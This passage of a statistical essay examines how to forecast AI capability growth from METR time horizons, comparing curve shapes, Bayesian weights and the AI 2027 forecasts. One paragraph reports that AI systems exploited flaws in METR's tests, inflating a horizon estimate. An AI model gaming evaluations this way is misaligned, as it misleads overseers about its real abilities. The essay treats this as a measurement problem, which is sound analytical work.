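Moss did not fit a broken line to the full series, because the computation takes a long time. A data science student who read the post later did. The break fell in early 2024, and ability grew more than seven times as fast after it as before. Stacking gave the broken line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. The 64% is not the probability that the trend broke. The student called the result a lean toward the broken line, since the two lines fitted almost equally well.

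METR staff objected more strongly to another of Moss's claims, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss argued that the hardest tasks of a given length lower the success rate by more than the easiest ones raise it. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects most of this variation because they fit it to all tasks of each length. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon is 42 minutes. Moss's analysis gives about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for tasks chosen at random.

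Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian analysis and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspects that Moss's figure is low because Moss's analysis treats errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have a measured human time. The dispute affects the trend less than the choice of curve does. Switching from average tasks to random ones delays the projected date of a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight line and 10 on the quadratic. Switching curves moves that date by 34 to 44 months.

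### A forecast that includes "never"

Moss used 125 years because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has linked a horizon of that length to AI systems that can automate coding. At 50% success, the four curves give these dates:

| Curve | Mean date for one month | Mean date for 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
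| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | – |

An analyst who gives each of the four curves 25% of the weight cannot average their dates, because the S-curve's date is effectively infinite. Averaging the other three dates gives December 2030, but it raises those curves' combined weight from 75% to 100%.

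Averaging the curves' probabilities for each date avoids the problem, because the S-curve contributes zero. The averages in the table use a skewed distribution (a shifted log-normal) for each of the other curves, matched to that curve's mean and interval. The last column instead gives each idea a third of the weight. The quadratic and the power law share one third because both describe smooth acceleration.

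| 125-year horizon reached | Equal weight per curve | Equal weight per idea |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 4% | 3% |
| By the end of 2030 | 40% | 27% |
| By the end of 2032 | 69% | 59% |
| Never | 25% | 33% |
| Median date | November 2031 | July 2032 |

When each curve has equal weight, the combined forecast has no mean date, and its 90% interval runs from January 2029 to "never". The median is still a date because more than half of the probability falls on actual dates. If the S-curve had half the weight or more, the median would be "never".

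Such a forecast is clearest when it gives the chance of "never" first and then the probabilities for a few dates. An analyst can add the median date for the cases in which the threshold is reached, here October 2030, but should label it as conditional because it is 13 months earlier than the median of the full forecast.

The forecast is sensitive to the S-curve's weight. Cutting it from 25% to 10% moves the median to February 2031. "Never" means only that the fitted ceiling lies below 125 years. A new technique could start another period of growth, which none of the four curves can represent.

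### One speed-up or steady acceleration

Epoch AI tested forecasts more directly. It used its own index, the log of METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation and decided in advance that the main score would be the error over the six months after each cutoff.

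A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, did best on the first three measures. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single line predicted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML may not have sped up because it gives AI systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

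The support from three of the four measures is weaker than it sounds because they cover many of the same AI systems, and all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The test periods also overlap. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons and January 2025 for WeirdML, leaving only two to four separate six-month periods up to the report's publication. Cutoffs before September 2024 can't be used to test the winning candidate because there were no reasoning systems yet to fit a line to.

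Epoch AI checked its rankings with a method it calls approximate, dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series when it used daily values. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 observations or fewer, one such trial is enough. But dropping one point changes the data very little. For a well-behaved statistic based on 20 points, the results vary only about a quarter as much as they would across fresh samples. The best-performing set can therefore leave out curves that would win on another, equally typical sample of AI systems. Even so, several accelerating curves performed well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

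The BIC test estimates when the trend changed. It fits a straight line and a broken line to the logs of METR's record-setting horizons, and the broken line had the lower BIC. The test then repeats the broken-line fit several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the points, and records each break date.

| Percentile of the break date | Date |
|---|---|
| 5th | January 2023 |
| 25th | February 2024 |
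| 50th | April 2024 |
| 75th | May 2024 |
| 95th | May 2024 |

The middle half of the dates covers less than three months, but this narrow range understates the uncertainty. Every trial keeps four fifths of the same data, so even for a well-behaved estimate the spread would be only about half the true sampling error. The list of 15 systems that Ge and colleagues use also has no record-setter between GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so nothing measured in those six months can show where the break was. The fitted date is just the point where two lines drawn through the systems on either side of that gap meet.

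Epoch AI had estimated a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on its own index and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's horizons. The BIC test puts the break in METR's data half a year earlier than Epoch AI does. OpenAI released the first reasoning systems in September 2024, so they can't be the whole cause if growth sped up in April.

Epoch AI put the progress of reasoning systems at 14 index points a year as of September 2026, compared with 6 for other systems. It also published the values for the 13 reasoning systems that set records, so other curves can be fitted to them to test whether growth among reasoning systems is itself speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that growth in Anthropic's in-house index sped up in October 2025, so a line that breaks in that month is one natural candidate.

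| Candidate | RSS | AICc relative to the line | Index on 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14.7 | 0 | 184 |
| Quadratic | 13.2 | +3.0 | 191 |
| Break in October 2025, date taken from METR's study | 10.4 | −0.1 | 190 |
| Same break, date counted as fitted | 10.4 | +5.5 | 190 |

The broken line's slope increases from 12.5 to 17 points a year, a change about two standard errors from zero. The broken line ranks clearly below the straight line if the break date counts as a fitted parameter, and ties with it otherwise. METR found the date in a different index, which is a reason not to count it. But the Anthropic systems behind that index were competing in the same period and probably shared some of the same causes, so the two series are not independent evidence. The candidate curves differ by 6 or 7 points at the start of 2028, or about half a year of progress at the current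 rate.

The change appears larger in Anthropic's own data. METR estimates that the in-house index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and Infobae reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that estimate. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

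The result also depends on whether unreleased systems are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the data from released systems alone fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, with no change in the growth rate afterwards. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Adding the unreleased systems raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, rules out that explanation.

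Outsiders can't check this by fitting their own curves. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

The evidence that horizons follow a hyperbola, which would make them infinite at a finite date, is weaker than the evidence for a break in the trend. Moss fitted a hyperbola, and the data hardly changed the prior for that date. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the horizons of AI systems that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. An exponential fitted those horizons slightly better than a hyperbola ($R^2$ of 0.87 against 0.82), and the date at which the hyperbola reached infinity was very sensitive to noise when the fit was repeated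 on resampled data.

### How the scale can create a plateau

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data support a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered an S-curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

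Each candidate's score was its mean squared error on the raw time horizons, not on their logarithms. The S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential scored 340. These scores only make sense if they are in squared minutes, which implies typical errors of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

The seven constructed AI systems from the introduction have horizons from 2 to 137 minutes. If we fit the curve in minutes, missing the newest system's horizon by 10% adds 188 to the squared error, while predicting a horizon of zero for the oldest adds only 4. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest two or three systems. On the log scale, a 10% miss counts the same for every system.

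| Candidate | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings | Horizon two years after the last system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, fitted to log horizons | 202 | 0.27 | 38 hours |
| S-curve, fitted to horizons in minutes | 56 | 7.9 | 3.8 hours |

The S-curve fits much better than the line when errors are measured in minutes. When they are measured in doublings, its squared error is about 30 times the line's, because it predicts a horizon of half a minute for the oldest system instead of two minutes. The S-curve's midpoint falls about two months before the last system, although these systems follow a nearly straight line on the log scale. Horizons of 28, 79 and 137 minutes rise by about 50 and then 58 minutes, which in raw time looks like the steep middle of an S-curve. If the analyst fits the same S-curve to the logarithms, the best-fitting ceiling goes to infinity and the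 curve becomes the straight line. The choice of scale probably explains much of the disagreement between METR and Ge and colleagues about the midpoint.

A raw-scale fit assumes the same scatter in minutes for every system, which is implausible when horizons range from seconds to hours. It also depends most on the strongest systems, whose horizons are the least certain.

The comparison also favoured the S-curve because it was the only one of the five candidates fitted to minimise the score that Ge and colleagues used to compare them. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in log time, and the other three were fitted to successes and failures on individual tasks. One of those three multiplies two exponentials, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, and includes METR's curve as a limiting case. If it had been fitted to the same score, it could not have done worse than METR's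 curve, but its error was more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, that all the errors come from data used in the fitting, and that their candidates have more parameters. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not offer a forecast.

Later measurements are a better test, and the S-curve from Ge and colleagues doesn't fit them. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the midpoint, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in the data they used. Given their average error, the curve can be at most about 20 minutes away from any one system's horizon, so its ceiling can't be above roughly 5.2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, though the low end of its interval was 5. Faisal cites a working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. METR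 has changed its tasks since the data used by Ge and colleagues, but even if the change had doubled every horizon, the ceiling would be only about 10 hours.

Their more elaborate candidate multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can look exponential while new ones keep arriving, and levels off after the last. This candidate stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026, so the two were hardly distinguishable using earlier data. By then, a doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have reached about 5 hours. Both the candidate and METR's trend were therefore too low for 2026, and the faster growth since 2024 is evidence against both the old exponential and the plateau.

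A different S-curve, with a ceiling of several months or years, would fit all the measurements so far. Moss's S-curve is also harder to reject than the one Ge and colleagues fitted, because its ceiling is on ability, which behaves like a log scale.

### Why newer systems may not settle it

The candidate curves should separate as new AI systems come out, but measurements are also becoming less precise. If Moss's straight line and quadratic agree at the end of 2025, where his data stop, they would be only about one doubling apart a year later, judging by their crossing dates. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wider than that gap, running from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings.

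METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A horizon that long is largely extrapolated from the success curve, so it depends on the curve's shape and on a few long tasks.

Leaving out the unreliable values would make matters worse, because it would remove exactly the systems on which the candidate curves disagree. If only the strongest systems dropped out, the remaining trend could appear to level off. One alternative is to record such a system as "above 16 hours" and score each curve by the probability it gives to that statement, assuming, for example, that the error in a horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling.

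| Horizon the candidate predicts | Probability of a result above 16 hours | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 hours | 5% | −2.9 |
| 32 hours | 84% | −0.2 |
| 64 hours | 98% | −0.02 |

The score is strong evidence against a plateau at 5.2 hours but hardly distinguishes 32 hours from 64. So a suite that can't measure the strongest systems can still reject an early plateau, but it provides almost no evidence on whether growth is exponential or faster.

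Cheating causes a similar problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when attempts that exploited flaws in the tests counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The two values differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at four months per doubling. An analyst would see a slight fall since Opus 4.6 using the low value, but a sharp acceleration using the high one. More attempts at the same tasks can't settle which value to use, because the disagreement is about what counts as success.

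METR's November 2026 update addresses part of the problem with longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Moss's straight line gave 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The new figure is just below that interval, but the two analyses used different tasks, so it is not good evidence of further acceleration.

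Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Barry recalled hearing that, where METR had both a guess and a measured human time, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time. If guesses are too high for the longest tasks in particular, the trend will appear to bend upwards. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

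Growth also looks different on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's type of success curve through the middle of the two ranges gives a rough horizon for each month:

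| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 0.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four success rates imply that the 50% horizon grew rapidly and the 80% horizon grew slowly, because success now falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. All of these horizons lie at or outside the edge of the measured range, and the 80% values are extrapolated furthest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison for June to October and finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extensions of METR's chart predict. He concludes that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do in messy real work. OpenAI's figures support his conclusion as to how long the horizons are, but the growth rate at 50% success is not far from METR's.

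## Weights set by judgement when the data cannot decide

When rival curves fit the data about equally well, as Moss found for METR's results, a forecaster's weights depend mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Bayes' rule shows how much. For two candidates, it says

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor}\times\text{prior odds}$$

A prior weight of 45% on the first of two candidates means odds of 45 to 55. If the data favour neither candidate, the Bayes factor is 1 and the weight stays at 45%. If they favour the first candidate two to one, the odds become 90 to 55 and its weight rises to 62%.

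| Prior weight | Data favour neither | Two to one in favour | Ten to one in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 45% | 45% | 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 98% |

Two forecasters who initially give a model probabilities of 10% and 80% will still disagree widely after seeing evidence that favours one model over its rival by two to one. The data from the seven constructed AI systems give even weaker evidence. With the narrowest of the three parameter priors tried earlier, someone who initially gave the bent curve a probability of 45% would end at 44%.

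### How AI 2027 divided the weight

The best-known weights of this kind belong to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a company automates its coding in March 2027 and superintelligence follows. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

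The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years on METR's type of task, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would do. They split the weight among three shapes:

| Shape | Time for each doubling | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
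| Exponential | Always the same | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential | 10% less than the one before | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential | 10% more than the one before | 10% | 10% |

Lifland and Jurkovic gave acceleration so much weight partly because METR's horizons had grown faster since 2024, though they acknowledged that this evidence rested on few data points. Their other, conceptual reason was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for humans than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They were unsure whether this would hold for AI systems, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

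If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

With constant doubling times, they take $nT_0$. Going from 15 minutes to 10 working years of 2,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, and reaching Jurkovic's target takes about 10. Counting from March 2025, the shapes give these times:

| Shape | To a 10-year horizon | To a 1.5-month horizon |
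|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 months | 45 months |
| Superexponential | 37 months | 29 months |
| Subexponential | 168 months | 72 months |

Choosing between the first two shapes moves Lifland's date by three years and Jurkovic's by 16 months. The weights matter more when the extrapolation is longer.

The full forecast gave earlier dates because it assumed that AI systems would increasingly speed up AI research. At Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With all three growth shapes and the other uncertainties included, his median was August 2027.

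The second method first estimated when AI systems would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for the remaining gaps between those tasks and real work. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed. The published medians were:

| Forecast, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
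| Benchmark plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row includes a further judgement about factors outside both methods, such as geopolitics.

In May 2025, Lifland replaced the fixed 45% with a schedule. Growth was superexponential from the start in 25% of runs, and in the rest the chance that it had become superexponential rose as horizons got longer. This moved the median of the time-horizon method five months later. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved it 13 months, so the weights on the shapes influenced the forecast less than that judgement did. All the changes together moved the median to February 2029.

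### Six stories and eleven data points

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist who blogs as titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but the superexponential curve from *AI 2027* reached an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other curve gave a horizon of only a few months.

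titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

| Story | Jurkovic's target | Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth since 2024 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
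| Gradual acceleration over the whole period | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of the six and did not consider them equally likely. The mid-2026 dates have since passed without AI systems reaching horizons of that length.

Critics also objected to the superexponential candidate itself. In the formula above, the total time for infinitely many doublings is $T_0/(1-r)$, or 45 months, wherever the horizon starts. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. The forecast also treated the 10% reduction per doubling as exact, although the date is very sensitive to it.

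titotal pointed out, too, that the "exponential" candidate was not exponential in calendar time, because the forecast added research speed-ups to every shape. A reader who took the 45% at face value would have thought that Lifland gave steady growth as much weight as acceleration. In fact, at least 90% of his weight was on curves that bend upwards over time.

titotal doubted the conceptual argument that longer tasks become relatively easier. An amateur with tutorials can often do a week-long job, but a year-long one tends to take years of experience, and AI systems have fewer examples of such work to learn from. titotal offered no alternative forecast, arguing that precise dates would encourage overconfidence. The recommendation was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

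### The defence of a flawed forecast

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It liked the six stories and agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for superexponential growth. But it now thought superexponential growth deserved more than 45%, because of two conceptual arguments.

There are two arguments for expecting AI time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The first is that a system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The second is that very long tasks depend mainly on planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings of the horizon should need less progress.

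The first argument depends on measuring a task by how long humans take. If a horizon instead measures a task's intrinsic difficulty, there is no reason to expect it to become infinite. Even on the human measure, the argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, which the authors consider possible but unlikely. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that for software tasks whose results are easy to check, the acceleration is already well under way at 50% reliability, because AI systems can keep noticing and fixing their own errors. So the right weight may differ between kinds of task.

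The authors replied to the nanosecond test that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they tie doubling speed to ability rather than to the calendar date. This is a reasonable way to use the curve, but it means that the starting horizon and the doubling time can't vary independently.

Their broader defence was that people can't avoid acting on some forecast, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, must weigh a large cost now against benefits spread over a career. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it won't disrupt that career soon. Advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't remove the need for a forecast, because it could mean an equal chance of advanced AI in each of the next 1,000 years or a serious chance within five.

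The strongest evidence for this defence is what happened to the forecast after publication. titotal found that the code overstated how much AI systems would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder. Correcting this error alone moved the median nine months later. All the corrections, including some suggested by another reviewer, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Nobody could have found such errors if the forecast had been an unwritten hunch. This argument justifies writing the weights down, but it does not justify any particular weight for superexponential growth. It also does not resolve titotal's worry that readers may mistake a simulation for a measurement.

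### Moving the judgement elsewhere

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the three shapes with a single adjustable number for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Its median setting is superexponential, with each doubling needing 8% less progress than the last in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. At median settings, the new forecast put the arrival of Lifland's superhuman coder in December 2031, mostly because the project now expected AI systems to help less with research before then.

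The assumed shape of growth still mattered a lot. In the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, switching to a pure exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But with the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent systems, the exponential gave 2030. The choice of years used to estimate the growth rate therefore mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve.

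In the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), each author instead divides the weight among three methods of estimating when coding will be automated. The methods extrapolate METR's time horizons, AI company revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI assistance makes software engineers. The authors prefer uplift because they find it easier to say what level corresponds to automated coding, and because its growth should stay closer to exponential.

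In the simplest version of the model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is automated. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. The same change in the shape of the growth curve moved Lifland's date by three years in the old forecast, because it applied to 16 doublings.

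But the answer now depends heavily on present uplift, which is also uncertain. A METR study that probably underestimated the effect found an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, these starting points give 44 months and 13 months. The new method depends less on the shape of growth, but it still needs a judgement about uplift that can move the date by more than two years. Better studies of engineers could at least reduce that uncertainty, whereas nobody can yet observe how hard it is to go from one-year to two-year tasks.

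### Counting years without success

A more formal way to handle the weights starts from how long people have tried to build advanced AI without succeeding. Tom Davidson worked it out in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In its simplest form, each calendar year since 1956 counts as one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was $1/N$, the chance in the next year after $n$ failures is

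$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Each failure lowers the estimate a little. Davidson's central value for $N$ was 300. After 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success is 1 in 364 for 2021 and 16/379, or 4%, for 2021–2036 as a whole. With $N=100$, the chance for 2021–2036 is 9%.

Davidson also counted growth in research effort or computing power as attempts, which gives higher probabilities when those inputs grow quickly. He gave each version a prior weight, updated the weights on the fact that advanced AI had not yet arrived, and reached a central estimate of about an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2036.

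The chance of no success by 2020 was 82% with $N=300$ and 61% with $N=100$. If both values start with a weight of 50%, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 58% and 42%, and the combined chance of success for 2021–2036 falls from 6.6% to 6.2%. Six decades of failure therefore change the weights only slightly, and the result still depends mostly on the initial choices.

*AI 2027* used evidence about how close AI systems had come. Davidson deliberately left it out, so his result was a starting point for further updating. Six more years without success lower the chance of success in the following year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. In the calendar version, those six years count the same whether AI systems improved enormously or not at all.

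### Varying the weights

One safeguard is to publish a separate result for each candidate so that readers can apply their own weights. Readers need each candidate's probability for a few fixed dates as well as its median, as with Moss's curves. Lifland and Jurkovic's original tables separated results by method and forecaster, but not by the three shapes.

The next table does this for Lifland's 10-year target, without research speed-ups. It uses the forecast's 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, and assumes a log-normal distribution. Each mixture gives the weights on exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth, in that order.

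| Shape or mixture | Reached by the end of 2027 | Reached by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 42% |
| Superexponential | 39% | 88% |
| Subexponential | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| 90/0/10 | 5% | 38% |
| 65/25/10 | 13% | 50% |
| 45/45/10 | 20% | 59% |
| 10/80/10 | 32% | 75% |

Raising the superexponential weight from zero to 80% doubles the 2030 probability but multiplies the 2027 probability by about seven. A forecaster could defend "about as likely as not by 2030" under most of these weights, but could not defend a similar statement about 2027.

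Varying the weights does not test the settings within each candidate model. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before instead of 10%, as in the first of titotal's stories, the superexponential curve would reach the target in 22 months instead of 37. An analyst who tried every possible set of weights but kept the 10% fixed would miss this difference.

### Weight for a candidate nobody listed

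However a forecaster divides the weight among the three shapes, the probability for 2030 stays between 3% and 88%. But the true curve may be one that nobody listed. Reserving some weight for an unlisted curve is sensible, but Bayes' rule cannot update that weight, because the likelihood of the data under an unspecified curve is undefined. The forecaster has to choose both the weight and the prediction that goes with it.

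One way to show the effect of an unknown candidate is to give bounds. If the 45/45/10 mixture keeps 80% of the weight and the unknown candidate gets 20%, the probability for 2030 lies between 47% and 67%. The lower bound applies if the event has a probability of 0% under the unknown candidate, and the upper bound if it has a probability of 100%. For 2027 the range is 16% to 36%.

Forecasters usually assume that unknown factors cause delay. In the 2026 update, an author named Brendan thought the model's probabilities of automated coding were too high. He lowered them from 70% to 60% for January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% for January 2035. This has the same effect as moving 11% to 14% of the weight to a candidate model in which coding is not automated by 2035.

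Lifland made a similar adjustment in April 2025. His benchmark method gave a median of December 2028, but he set his overall median at 2030. A month later, the corrected method gave March 2030. He takes this as support for allowing for unknown errors, and he still does so, by a smaller amount. This is only one case, though, and an adjustment that always delays the forecast date would be wrong if the missing model predicted an earlier one.

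### Choosing weights before seeing the date

Forecasters who can see how each weight changes the answer may unintentionally choose weights that give the date they already expected. Lifland tried to avoid this when estimating how much easier successive doublings become, by comparing pairs of task lengths without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave an estimate that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. Comparing weeks with years gave 0.7.

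If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months. With a factor of 0.7, this happens after 15 months. Lifland chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past horizons poorly and partly because 0.7 seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Poor fit is a good reason to reject a value, but the second reason is closer to judging a setting by the forecast it produces, which the blind estimate was meant to prevent.

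In the 2026 update, the authors tried not to look at the results while setting most of their parameters, though they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased. Lifland did look at the simple uplift forecast before choosing his uplift settings. Kokotajlo guessed his settings without doing the calculations, then found that all three methods gave nearly the same date for automated coding, which made him slightly more confident. But all three sets of guesses came from one person who had been forecasting these events for years, so their errors are probably correlated. It would be a stronger test if a different forecaster set the parameters for each method without knowing the others' answers.

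## How far the confidence reaches in a safety prediction

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the weight to a curve on which AI systems can't reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks before 2028. The forecaster concludes that no AI system will break into a defended company network on its own before then. The 90% applies only to the curve, and the conclusion also depends on four other assumptions.

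| Assumption | How it could fail in this example |
|---|---|
| The curve holds beyond the data | Growth speeds up in 2027 |
| The metric tracks the hazard | Real break-ins depend on skills that the test tasks leave out |
| The tests resemble deployment | Attackers spend far more on computing than the testers did |
| The danger threshold is in the right place | Four-hour tasks are already enough for a break-in |

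Held-out scores test whether a curve holds, but only a short way beyond the data. In its comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI scored predictions at most 12 months ahead. No information criterion or cross-validation score tests the other assumptions, because analysts fit every candidate to the same recorded results. If the test tasks leave out an important skill, all the candidates are wrong and their ranking doesn't change.

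If the curve has a weight of 90% and each of the four assumptions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold, the probability that the whole argument holds is $0.9\times0.8^4$, or 37%. Better statistics can raise this only slightly. Increasing the curve's weight to 99% gives 41%, while raising just one of the assumptions from 80% to 95% gives 44%. The remaining 63% is the part of the forecast that needs support from somewhere other than the curve. It is not the probability of a break-in before 2028, since the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails.

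### Forecasts that have met their outcomes

Some published forecasts have now reached their target dates. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 AI systems. Two methods predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-curve. That measure is either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a system's results across several benchmarks.

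They tested the methods with an expanding window over four groups of systems, in order of release. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for frontier systems, on a scale where a perfect score is 1:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting PC-1 from the release date worked best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their forecasts because nearly every frontier system has an Elo rating. Some of their test windows lasted only two months, and they acknowledged having little evidence about longer forecasts, yet their own forecasts extended much further, to early 2027. Their predicted scores for January 2026 can now be compared with actual results.

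Most benchmarks have two forecasts. The low one assumes a simple scaffold, the software that gives an AI system its tools and runs it in a loop. The high one also uses the best results on public leaderboards, where developers had tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

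| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
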